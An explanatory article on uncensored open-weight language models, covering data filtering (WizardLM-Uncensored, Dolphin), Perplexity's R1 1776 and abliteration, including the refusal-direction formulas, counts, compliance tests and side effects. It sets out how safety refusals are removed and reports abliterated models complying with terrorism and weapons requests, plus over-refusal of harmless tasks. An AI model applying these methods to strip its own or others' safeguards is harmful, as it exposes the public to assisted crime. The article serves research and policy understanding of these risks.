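# Abliteration and uncensored versions of open-weight language models

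## Models retrained to refuse less: WizardLM-Uncensored, Dolphin and R1 1776

An uncensored model is a language model that someone has altered to refuse fewer requests. Many developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that come out of training and determine how a model responds, so anyone can download one of these open-weight models, run it on their own machine, change it and publish the result as a derivative model. Users of a closed model such as GPT-4 or Claude can only send requests to a company's servers. The first people to uncensor open-weight models retrained them. Since 2024 many have turned to abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress refusals without retraining.

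### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The resulting base model continues any text fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions and has not yet been taught to decline any. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, turns it into a chat model.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stages of Tülu 3, a model with public training data. Its developers first trained it to imitate sample answers, then to favour the better of two answers, and finally rewarded it for correct results in areas such as mathematics and code. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, largely by showing it examples of declining. Tülu 3's safety examples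 span 36 topics, some of which have little to do with danger, such as incomplete requests and questions that treat the model as a person. Outsiders cannot see the equivalent data for most other models, including open-weight ones such as Llama and Mistral.

Refusal is a learned behavior stored in a model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can train it away. The original developer can do little about that. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a fault for every user at once, but releasing a safer version of a published model does not change the copies people have already downloaded. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), people published 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026, and others repackaged each one into compressed formats 2.4 times on average. One account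 with 936 of these repackaged models has since disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs reports that downstream copies are still in circulation.

### WizardLM-Uncensored

Developers built the open chat models of early 2023, including Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, by fine-tuning a base model, often Meta's LLaMA, on questions and ChatGPT's answers to them. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests, so some of those answers were refusals. In May 2023 Eric Hartford, a software engineer, published versions of WizardLM trained without the refusals.

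Hartford explained in *Uncensored Models* that models inherit refusals by imitation. A model trained on examples that include refusals learns when to refuse and how to word it. One instruction in WizardLM's data is to play a spy and hide the message "meet me tonight" in a list of quotations about success, and the recorded answer is a refusal to assist with espionage.

To make WizardLM refuse less, Hartford removed as many refusals and moralizing answers as possible from the set of about 70,000 examples and repeated WizardLM's original training on the rest. The new model was trained from the same base without most of the refusals, so nothing had to be removed from a finished chat model. Hartford released it in three sizes, the smallest of which, WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, drew a complaint on Hugging Face.

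Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) call this kind of training "de-aligned" in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models in cybercrime. They contrast it with "toxic" training, in which the developer adds harmful material to make the model better at producing it. Hartford only removed material, and this filtering taught the model nothing new about dangerous subjects.

### Hartford's four arguments

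*Uncensored Models* both explained and defended such models. Hartford thought it "unarguably a good thing" for a popular web service open to anyone to resist dangerous questions, such as how to build a bomb, but he argued that other models should exist alongside those services.

Part of Hartford's case was cultural. Hartford wrote that ChatGPT broadly follows American popular culture and American law, with a liberal slant, whereas "every demographic and interest group deserves their model." This is a strong argument on contested questions. Rager and colleagues mapped the topics that several chat models refuse and found that the models were similar on illegal activities but differed widely on politics. But Hartford's filter removed both kinds of refusal, and few of the groups named in the post (Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims) are asking for a model that helps with fraud.

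Removing refusals also doesn't give a group a model with its own values. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, compared the Chinese model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with an abliterated copy. The original refused in 23 of its 27 answers about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the copy refused in none of its 27. Yet the copy still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, with a probability between 0.77 and 0.98 depending on the language and script of the question, although its answers on other points shifted toward Taiwan's position. Ko's copy was made by editing the model rather than by Hartford's filtering, but both methods work only by removing something.

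Hartford also pointed to legitimate uses, such as writing novels with murderers in them, erotic role-play and satisfying curiosity. The spy puzzle is good evidence that refusals catch harmless requests, but it is harder to tell how much of the demand is harmless. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious, built for purposes such as hacking, fraud or malware. The rest could be used for good or bad ends. Only 92 were for erotic role-play or storytelling. These proportions are rough, because an AI model sorted the applications without any manual check, and public code is a poor guide to private uses such as writing a novel. The survey does establish that honest and malicious developers build on the same models.

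Hartford also argued from ownership, writing "It's *my* computer, it should do what I want" and comparing the model to a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife. This is hard to fault as a claim about what an adult may run in private, but it covers only altering one's own copy, and Hartford was publishing copies for everyone. Hartford did accept that ownership brings responsibility. The notes to *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, released by Hartford's group Quixi AI (formerly Cognitive Computations), make users responsible for whatever they do with the model, as they would be with a gun or a car. But if a user injures somebody else, holding the user responsible afterward helps only if someone can find them.

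Hartford's last argument was for "composable" alignment, in which each user adds a chosen set of values as a separate layer. Hartford held that this requires a chat model with no such values built in. Ko's experiment gives the idea some support. Ko gave the abliterated Qwen a four-sentence system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) setting out Taiwan's position. On a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taipei's), the model's sovereignty scores rose from between −0.15 and +0.20 to between +0.93 and +0.97. Ko cautions that the prompt stated the facts the test asked about, and presumes that a prompt asserting the opposite would work as well. This flexibility suits people who want to choose a model's values, but relying on a separate layer is a serious weakness for safety because users can leave it out.

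Hartford's group, Cognitive Computations, later qualified the word "uncensored". In its notes to *WizardLM-1.0-Uncensored-Llama2-13b*, it wrote that LLaMA has "inherent ethical beliefs", so no model is "truly uncensored". "Beliefs" is a loose word here. A base model's predictions reflect attitudes common in the human-written text it learned from, and filtering the fine-tuning examples leaves those attitudes in place.

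Ko found that Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model from the American company Nvidia, answered a question about Taiwan differently depending on the script, even before anyone had altered the model. Asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 when the sentence was in the Simplified characters of mainland China, and 0.06 when the same sentence was in the Traditional characters of Taiwan. In 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found Beijing's terminology 3.7 times as often in Simplified text about Taiwan as in Traditional text. Ordinary web text is therefore a plausible source of the gap, but this is unproven because Nvidia also used training data generated with Chinese models.

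### Dolphin

Hartford's next project applied the same filter on a far larger scale. Microsoft researchers had described Orca, a small model trained on GPT-4's explanations, and Hartford suspected they would never release the data. In *Dolphin*, Hartford announced a reconstruction of it with about 1 million answers from GPT-4 and 3.5 million from GPT-3.5, with instances of "alignment, refusal, avoidance, and bias" removed. Users were to add their own alignment layer.

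Cognitive Computations pitched the third generation of Dolphin to businesses. It promised users of *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* that "You decide the alignment", and complained that the providers of closed models change them without notice and can read their customers' queries. Dolphin models now power 30% of the GitHub applications that 10a Labs found. 10a Labs attributed this mainly to convenience, because Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, offers Dolphin in its standard catalogue.

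In the notes to *dolphin 2.2 70b*, Hartford advised users to add their own alignment layer before offering the model as a service, warning that it would otherwise comply even with unethical requests. Nothing enforces this advice. Venice.ai, a company that sells online access to AI models, commissioned its own edition of Dolphin from Hartford and uses the lack of refusals as a selling point. 10a Labs lists this edition among Venice.ai's explicitly uncensored offerings.

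The method has changed as well. WizardLM-Uncensored started from a base model, while Dolphin X1 8B, which Featherless' *Dolphin X1 8B* (2025) dates to October 2025, started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned for chat. The team's newest general release, *Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano* (2026), alters a small model from the company Arcee AI through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answering instead of giving it answers to copy. The Dolphin team argues that models already learn to lean toward being a cautious, harmless assistant in the first stage of training, and that fine-tuning on compliant answers is too weak to change this. Hartford's group had noted the same leaning in LLaMA as a limit on what filtering could do, but the Dolphin team treats it as a problem that engineering can solve. On the team's own test, the new model answered 100% of the questions,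 against 77% for Arcee's preview version and under 5% for gpt-oss 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. These percentages don't measure the quality of the answers.

### R1 1776

In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, an uncensored version of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Perplexity retrained the model to answer questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive, which R1 avoided even when people ran it on their own computers.

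In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) call this "local" censorship, meaning it is specific to one developer's policies, unlike the "global" censorship that nearly all chat models share, such as declining to help make weapons. They collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three other models did not flag as harmful. R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of its replies and gave a stock statement favourable to China in the rest. Removing refusals alone could therefore leave most of the censorship in place.

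Perplexity retrained R1 by adding examples, whereas Hartford had removed them. It identified about 300 censored topics and, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, built a training set of about 40,000 prompts around them. The company said in a post quoted by eWeek that it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that the company tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions in several languages, and that the model scored on a par with the original in mathematics and reasoning.

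The outside evidence on R1 1776 is mixed. When Naseh and colleagues put 10,030 questions to the model, it censored none of them. For 600 of those questions, they compared its answers with those the original R1 gave once they had bypassed its censorship. One OpenAI model judged the original's answers more accurate in 58% of cases, and another did so in 62.5%. R1 1776 had, for example, wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests. The judges were AI models rather than historians, but the result counts against Perplexity's description of its model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". It also shows that R1 already contained much of the suppressed information.

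Rager and colleagues found that a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 answered political questions freely at full precision. After compression to 8 bits, a routine step that rounds the weights to save memory, it again refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics. Perplexity had been serving the compressed version to its customers, and fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. The retraining had evidently suppressed the old behaviour without removing it. This one case gives some support to Hartford's technical argument that values added to a model that already has others may not last.

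### Four meanings of "uncensored"

WizardLM-Uncensored and R1 1776 are both called uncensored, but Hartford set out to remove safety refusals, such as refusals to help with a crime, while Perplexity set out to remove political censorship. The compressed version of R1 1776 that Rager and colleagues studied still refused requests about weapons, self-harm and fraud.

Evaluators, like users, can confuse safety refusals with political censorship. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, because many asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting. Evaluators can also mistake censorship for safety. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will assist with propaganda, Chinese models complied less than most Western ones. After testing 50 factually grounded claims critical of China,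 the researchers concluded that political censorship accounted for part of the difference.

Elsewhere "uncensored" means that a model will write sexual content. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, lists as uncensored Pygmalion-13B, a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned on sexual and other adult material. Some researchers also use the word for base models that never learned to refuse. Lin and colleagues, for example, count Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has more than 19 million downloads. Their total of 11,598 uncensored models is therefore not comparable with 10a Labs' count of 3,471 originals, which includes only models whose safety behaviour someone had deliberately changed.

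## The 2024 experiment that traced refusal to one direction

Hartford and Perplexity changed their models by training them on different examples. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed that a model can be uncensored without training. In each of 13 open-weight chat models, they found one direction in the activations that controls whether the model refuses. They removed that direction by editing the weights, and abliteration developed from this edit.

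The team first looked for the "refusal circuit", the particular components inside a model that work together to produce a refusal. They could identify it only roughly, so they looked instead for a pattern in the model's activity as a whole. They described this change of approach in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post from April 27, 2024 that previewed the paper.

### Activations and the residual stream

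A model's weights stay the same from one request to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes with those weights as it processes a text, so they vary with the text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from them and adds the result back in. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for each possible next token.

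A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a flat sheet of paper. The vectors in a language model have thousands of numbers, but the same geometry applies. Earlier researchers had found directions in this space that correspond to concepts such as truth, sentiment and humor. The further an activation extends along one of these directions, the more strongly the concept is present. Arditi and colleagues tested whether refusal also has such a direction.

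### How the researchers found the direction

The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gave them a direction that points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Averaging keeps what the harmful instructions have in common, while the details of individual requests mostly cancel out.

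This calculation gave a candidate for every layer and for several token positions. The researchers tested all the candidates on a separate set of instructions and chose one per model, which they called the refusal direction. Removing it had to suppress refusals while leaving the model's responses to harmless requests almost unchanged, and adding it had to cause refusals.

### Directional ablation

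Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction:

x' = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

Here x is the activation, r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to a length of 1, and x' is the result. The term r̂ᵀx is the component of x along r̂, a single number found by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the products.

In a two-dimensional example, let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5). The component of x along r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Seven times r̂ is (4.2, 5.6), and subtracting this from x leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new vector has no component along r̂, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

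An activation such as (4, −3) already has a component of zero, so ablation doesn't change it. Similarly, most harmless prompts have almost no component along the refusal direction, whereas harmful ones have a large one, as Arditi explained in a comment on the post, which appears in *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*. The team also tried subtracting the same fixed amount from every activation. This suppressed refusals about as well, but it pushed harmless activations far from their normal values and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

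### Making the change permanent

This kind of ablation happens while the model is running and has to be repeated at every layer for every token. Weight orthogonalization builds the same change into the weights.

It works because the residual stream is a sum. The sum starts with the token's initial vector, and each layer adds more vectors to it. If the initial vector has no component along r̂ and no layer ever adds one, the sum never has one either, and there is nothing left to ablate. A layer produces what it adds by multiplying its input by a matrix, a grid of weights, so its output is always a mixture of the matrix's columns. Removing the component along r̂ from every column guarantees that the output has none. The formula is the same as before, with the matrix W in place of x:

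W' = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

In the toy example, a column (5, 5) becomes (0.8, −0.6), and no multiple of (0.8, −0.6) has any component along r̂.

Arditi and colleagues proved that this edit is equivalent to ablating the direction at every step. The edit, however, produces an ordinary set of weights that its maker can publish and others can run without knowing anything about activations.

### What happened to refusals

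The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested ablation on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set with categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. The unedited models refused nearly all of them, but ablation sharply reduced refusals and led the models to produce harmful content. For Llama-3 8B, the share of replies with a typical refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that another model, Llama Guard 2, classed as safe fell from 97% to 15%.

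The researchers measured both refusal and harmfulness because either measure alone can mislead. When they asked an edited Llama-3 70B for proof that the Earth is flat, it explained that the Earth is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. An edited Qwen 72B began one reply with a standard refusal but then helped with the request.

In a test on 100 harmless instructions, adding the direction made the models start refusing. Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Together, the two tests show that the direction controls refusal. Llama-3 8B with the direction removed could still write out a refusal when a user asked for that exact sentence, so the edit did not just block stock phrases.

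The researchers then measured how often the edited models complied with 159 requests from HarmBench, another public test set. They tested each model with and without its default system prompt.

| Edited model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
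| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The unedited Llama-2 7B complied with none of the requests, and the unedited Qwen 7B complied with 7%. GCG, a method that computes a separate string of odd text to append to each request, reached 34.5% on Llama-2 7B and 79.5% on Qwen 7B. The single general edit was about as effective as GCG on Qwen 7B.

Llama-2's default system prompt is an explicit instruction to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen's is a single neutral sentence. The large gap for Llama-2 suggests that the edited model still follows an instruction to avoid harm. But the prompt's wording doesn't fully explain the gap, since the edited Qwen 7B still complied with 75.5% of requests when given Llama-2's prompt. Across 12 system-prompt conditions, the edited Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0% compliance with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, compared with 76.7% and 5.9 points for Qwen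 7B. Llama-2 seems to be more responsive to system prompts in general.

The Llama-2 results show that a system prompt can still keep a model from carrying out some harmful requests after the refusal direction is removed. But the prompt is a weak safeguard because users can leave it out, just as they can leave out Hartford's separate alignment layer.

### What happened to other abilities

The edited models kept nearly all their general ability. On tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, scores dropped less than 1% on average, and most of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 48.1 to 41.8.

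All 13 models did worse, however, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Their scores fell by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Many of the questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise. The edited version acknowledged that there was no definitive proof but suggested reasons for a cover-up. The mechanism that leads a model to refuse requests may also help it reject false premises.

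### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues called the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. That fairly describes their two tests, but it does not mean the direction is unique. They presented the work as an "existence proof" and did not test whether other directions would have the same effect.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for other directions that control refusal. They started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step, rather than subtracting averages, until removing it produced answers to harmful requests, adding it produced refusals, and replies to harmless requests stayed the same. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of directions that worked. Each cone consists of up to five directions at right angles to one another, plus every mixture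 of them in positive proportions. But as the researchers added dimensions, more of the directions in the cone worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

Directions at right angles might still belong to one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one of two such directions also weakened the other in later layers. They then searched for and found several directions that do not affect each other in this way. Removing any one of these suppressed some refusals, and in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together worked better than removing the original direction. This is good evidence against a unique refusal direction but weaker evidence for separate mechanisms, because the researchers optimized every direction toward the same target replies, which they had generated using the original direction.

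Their method also lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less on average. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 61.1 to 56.7 with their method and to 52.8 with the subtraction method. Some of the loss that Arditi and colleagues measured therefore probably came from how they picked the direction, rather than from removing refusals.

A direction can also be specific to one kind of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 types, including refusals to answer incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. The directions were clearly different, with a typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. But adding almost any of them made three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The choice of direction mainly changed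 the wording of the refusals. Some mentioned safety or the law, and others expressed confusion about the question.

Removing directions had a more selective effect. After Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. On a pooled set of harmful requests, most directions computed from a single type of refusal eliminated less than a quarter of refusals when removed, while one computed from a mixture of all 11 types eliminated between 69.5% and 87.1%, depending on the model. Different types of refusal evidently have much in common, and one well-chosen direction can capture most of what they share, which is enough for making an uncensored model.

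### Whether the direction represents refusal or harm

Arditi and colleagues chose the direction for its effects and left open what it represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger", since it separates harmful instructions from harmless ones. Their tests on four base models, which have not had safety training, also point that way. Harmful instructions strongly activated the refusal direction taken from the corresponding chat model, and harmless ones did not. Safety training appears to connect refusal to a distinction that the model already makes.

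Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, they took the harmfulness direction from the instruction and the refusal direction from the tokens that follow it. When they pushed activations along the harmfulness direction, models treated harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing how the model classified the instruction. If this is right, an abliterated model may still represent a request as harmful even though it no longer refuses, and a monitoring tool could detect this. *HARC* (2026) uses the same idea in a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together to make a model harder to jailbreak.

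Later measurements have made the harm signal look less useful. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the harm and refusal readings rose and fell together. In one condition, 94% of refused requests crossed the alarm threshold on the refusal reading, against 27% of answered ones, and the harm reading separated the two groups in the same way. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared internal monitors with the models' own refusals at the same false-alarm rate and found that the monitors had no advantage. In one of its comparisons, each of the three models answered between 366 and 568 persuasively worded harmful requests that the monitor also missed.

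In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last token of the instruction explained the harm readings in 71 of 75 training runs, so the readings may depend more on how a request ends than on what it asks for. Some consistent signal remained after the researchers corrected for this. Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments are still good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but it is much less clear that reading the harm direction reveals anything that the model's refusal would not.

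### The decision to publish

Publishing the method gave people a new way to strip safety training from open-weight models. The team defended publication mainly by arguing that it added no new risk. Other researchers had already shown that fine-tuning on harmful examples undoes safety training cheaply, and Hartford had released WizardLM-Uncensored almost a year earlier. The team also pointed out in its post that every model in the study had a publicly available base model without safety training. This second point is weaker, because base models do not reliably follow instructions. The team also wanted people who decide whether to release more powerful models to know how fragile the safeguards are.

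The main objection to publishing the method is that it made uncensoring much easier. The researchers estimated that it could remove a 70-billion-parameter model's refusals for less than $5 of computing. When they fine-tuned Llama-3 8B for comparison, training took only about 10 minutes, but they first had to assemble 243 harmful requests with compliant answers. The edit requires no such answers. Arditi and colleagues accepted that it "marginally lowers the bar" but did not think it substantially changed the risk of releasing a model's weights. They also expected that misuse, a fairly low risk in 2024, could become a significant one as models improved. That prospect makes their warning more valuable, but it also increases the potential harm from spreading a method that might work on later models.

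Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later reconsidered the decision in a review below *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. Nanda had assumed that anyone who really wanted a jailbroken model would fine-tune one, and that one such person could supply everyone else. "I was wrong on that one—there was real demand!" Nanda wrote, and guessed that the method caught on because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning and because other people built good tools and tutorials. Nanda still believes jailbroken open models would have been available either way.

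Hartford's releases support that belief, but they do not show how many uncensored models there would otherwise have been. An edit that costs a few dollars and needs no example answers lets people uncensor models that few would have bothered to fine-tune. The benefit to policy is also uncertain. Nanda thinks the paper probably made people more aware of how fragile safeguards are, but he does not know whether this changed anything. He thinks the paper's largest effect was its influence on other research.

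## How abliterated models behave and how far they have spread

Hobbyists took up Arditi and colleagues' method within months. A developer known as FailSpy packaged it as reusable code, and a guide by Maxime Labonne popularized it under the name "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". According to *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), an account called huihui-ai now has the largest public catalog of abliterated models.

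Abliteration once required a senior data scientist at a leading lab, according to Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice. Programs such as Heretic have since automated it, and NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that it can take only a few minutes. Schwartz says a $400 laptop can run the resulting model.

### Counting the models

In May 2026 NPR found over 6,000 abliterated models listed on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that abliterated models now outnumber models uncensored by other methods. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July. Both counts depend on how uploaders label their models, so they miss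 uncensored models with other names.

Other counts are larger, but they measure different things. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for 18 keywords and collected 8,608 repositories, the pages where the site stores models. One keyword was "roleplay", which can match models that still refuse harmful requests. More than half of the models were in GGUF, a file format suited to home computers, so many were probably repackaged copies of other entries. Including copies raises 10a Labs' count from 3,471 originals to about 11,800 repositories.

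Lin and colleagues inferred the figure of 11,598. They started with 1,218 models known to be uncensored, mapped how 17,104 models descended from one another and from particular training data, and used software to predict which of the rest were uncensored. They then tested 84 randomly chosen models from those it flagged and found that all were uncensored, which suggests an error rate below about 4%. The prediction is therefore sound under their definition of uncensored, which also includes base models such as Mistral-7B-v0.1.

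NPR's two figures are the best guide to growth because they track one label over time, but part of the tenfold rise may come from more uploaders using that label.

Sokhansanj found that 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads, so the editing choices of a few accounts determine what most users run. However, the number of downloads can differ from the number of users because a rented cloud machine may download the same model again each time it starts. Hugging Face also hides the download numbers for some repositories.

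Some users now access uncensored models through hosted services instead of downloading them. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to hosted models. By September 2026 a startup called Abliteration AI was selling access to its own abliterated version of GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the startup does not release the altered weights. Download counts therefore don't include its customers, who don't need hardware that can run a model of this size.

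### How often the models comply

Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the modified models on unsafe prompts about subjects such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Size mattered little, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion. The 80% figure covers modified models in general, not just abliterated ones.

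Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, found still higher rates in a July 2026 pilot. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Each request was a single message with no jailbreak attempt. Two of the models were community versions stripped of their safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Two models are too few to establish a typical rate, but the results fit Sokhansanj's.

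The measured gap between an original model and its uncensored copy depends on the test. In the same pilot, compliance across the sample rose from 17% to 42% when testers kept a request's technical content but changed its stated purpose from causing harm to doing research. A test with openly malicious prompts will therefore make the original look safer, and the effect of the edit look larger, than one with plausible cover stories.

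GLM-5.3 is an extreme case. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the published model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that removing the safeguards altogether cost about $1,200. The altered model then complied with every harmful request in Anthropic's tests, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) writes in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards held up in the comparison, but it sells Claude as a competing closed model and has an interest in the result. If its figures are right, removing GLM-5.3's safeguards mostly saves an attacker the trouble of getting around them.

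### Why compliance is not the same as useful help

A compliance rate measures how often a model attempts to answer a request. The answer may be wrong, vague or no better than a web search, and uncensoring does not add knowledge to a model.

One of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability illustrates the difference. The model had to build a working attack on a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56. GLM-5.3 came close to a restricted model on this test but failed in 88% of attempts.

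In a second test, models had to take full control of various open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks, and its predecessor GLM-5.2 in none. GLM-5.2 probably failed because it lacked the ability rather than because it refused. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop such attacks.

Some uncensored models already have a compliance rate of 100%, but their capabilities can keep growing. Abliteration therefore becomes more dangerous with each stronger release, even if it removes refusals no better than it did in 2024. Open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the International AI Safety Report, which NPR cites.

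Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure usefulness separately by comparing the models' answers with what a competent person could find online in a similar time. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information. Only two of the 27 had had their safety training removed, so at least 13 of the 15 still had it. The safety training that abliteration removes was therefore already unreliable at preventing such answers.

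Besides providing information, abliterated models can encourage users. Samuel Hunter, NCITE's director of academic research, told NPR that some respond to a plan to build a bomb with cheerful enthusiasm. Hunter worries that this could push an isolated person further. The observation comes from demonstrations, and compliance tests don't measure such enthusiasm.

### What else the edit changes

Abliteration can lower a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, although people often say it removes refusals and leaves everything else alone. The 2024 experiments found a small drop, which persists in models that people use. One of huihui-ai's most popular releases, an abliterated Qwen3.5-27B with about 216,000 downloads, scores 34.5% on the single-answer version of TruthfulQA, while the original scores 40.3%. The two are almost level on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the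 abliterated model scores 83.8% and the original 84.4%.

Benchmarks like these measure ability, but Fafuła looked for changes in a model's inclinations, using a task with nothing to refuse. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether a share price would rise or fall over the coming weeks. It received a fixed set of analysts' reports and the transcript of a debate, and had to state its confidence and criticize its own decision in one sentence. Weekly price movements are close to random, so a consistent difference between two models reflects a leaning rather than better judgment.

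Fafuła compared Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B with huihui-ai's abliterated copies. Each of the four models made 5,400 decisions, five per week for each of 60 Warsaw-listed companies over 18 weeks. The originals refused none of theirs, so abliteration had no refusals to remove, but the copies still made different decisions from the originals.

| Change after abliteration | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
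|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Decisions with a one-week horizon | −0.24 points | −42.0 points |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

Both abliterated copies were more optimistic, but their confidence moved in opposite directions. Gemma's average confidence barely changed, although the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16% to 30%. Abliteration does not seem to simply make models bolder, since that should have made both more confident. The edit seems to interact with whatever else each model stores along the edited direction, and nobody can yet predict the result from the method alone.

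The optimism finding is the most secure, because Fafuła registered it as a hypothesis before collecting the data and it held for both large and mid-sized companies. A second registered hypothesis, about very low confidence, failed because almost no decision by any model fell in that range. The word list for measuring doubt was created after the run, so the result on doubt is exploratory. Loss of ability does not explain the shifts, since every model produced correctly formatted answers and the modified copy of Qwen followed the detailed instructions as well as the original did.

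It is less clear that losing refusals caused the change. The study did not test a third version of each model with an unrelated direction removed, so it cannot separate the effect of losing refusals from the effect of altering the weights at all. Both copies also came from one account, huihui-ai, which describes its Qwen3.5 edit as a "crude, proof-of-concept implementation". Wollschläger and colleagues had already shown that choosing the direction more carefully reduces the loss of performance on TruthfulQA, so a better edit might also shift decisions less.

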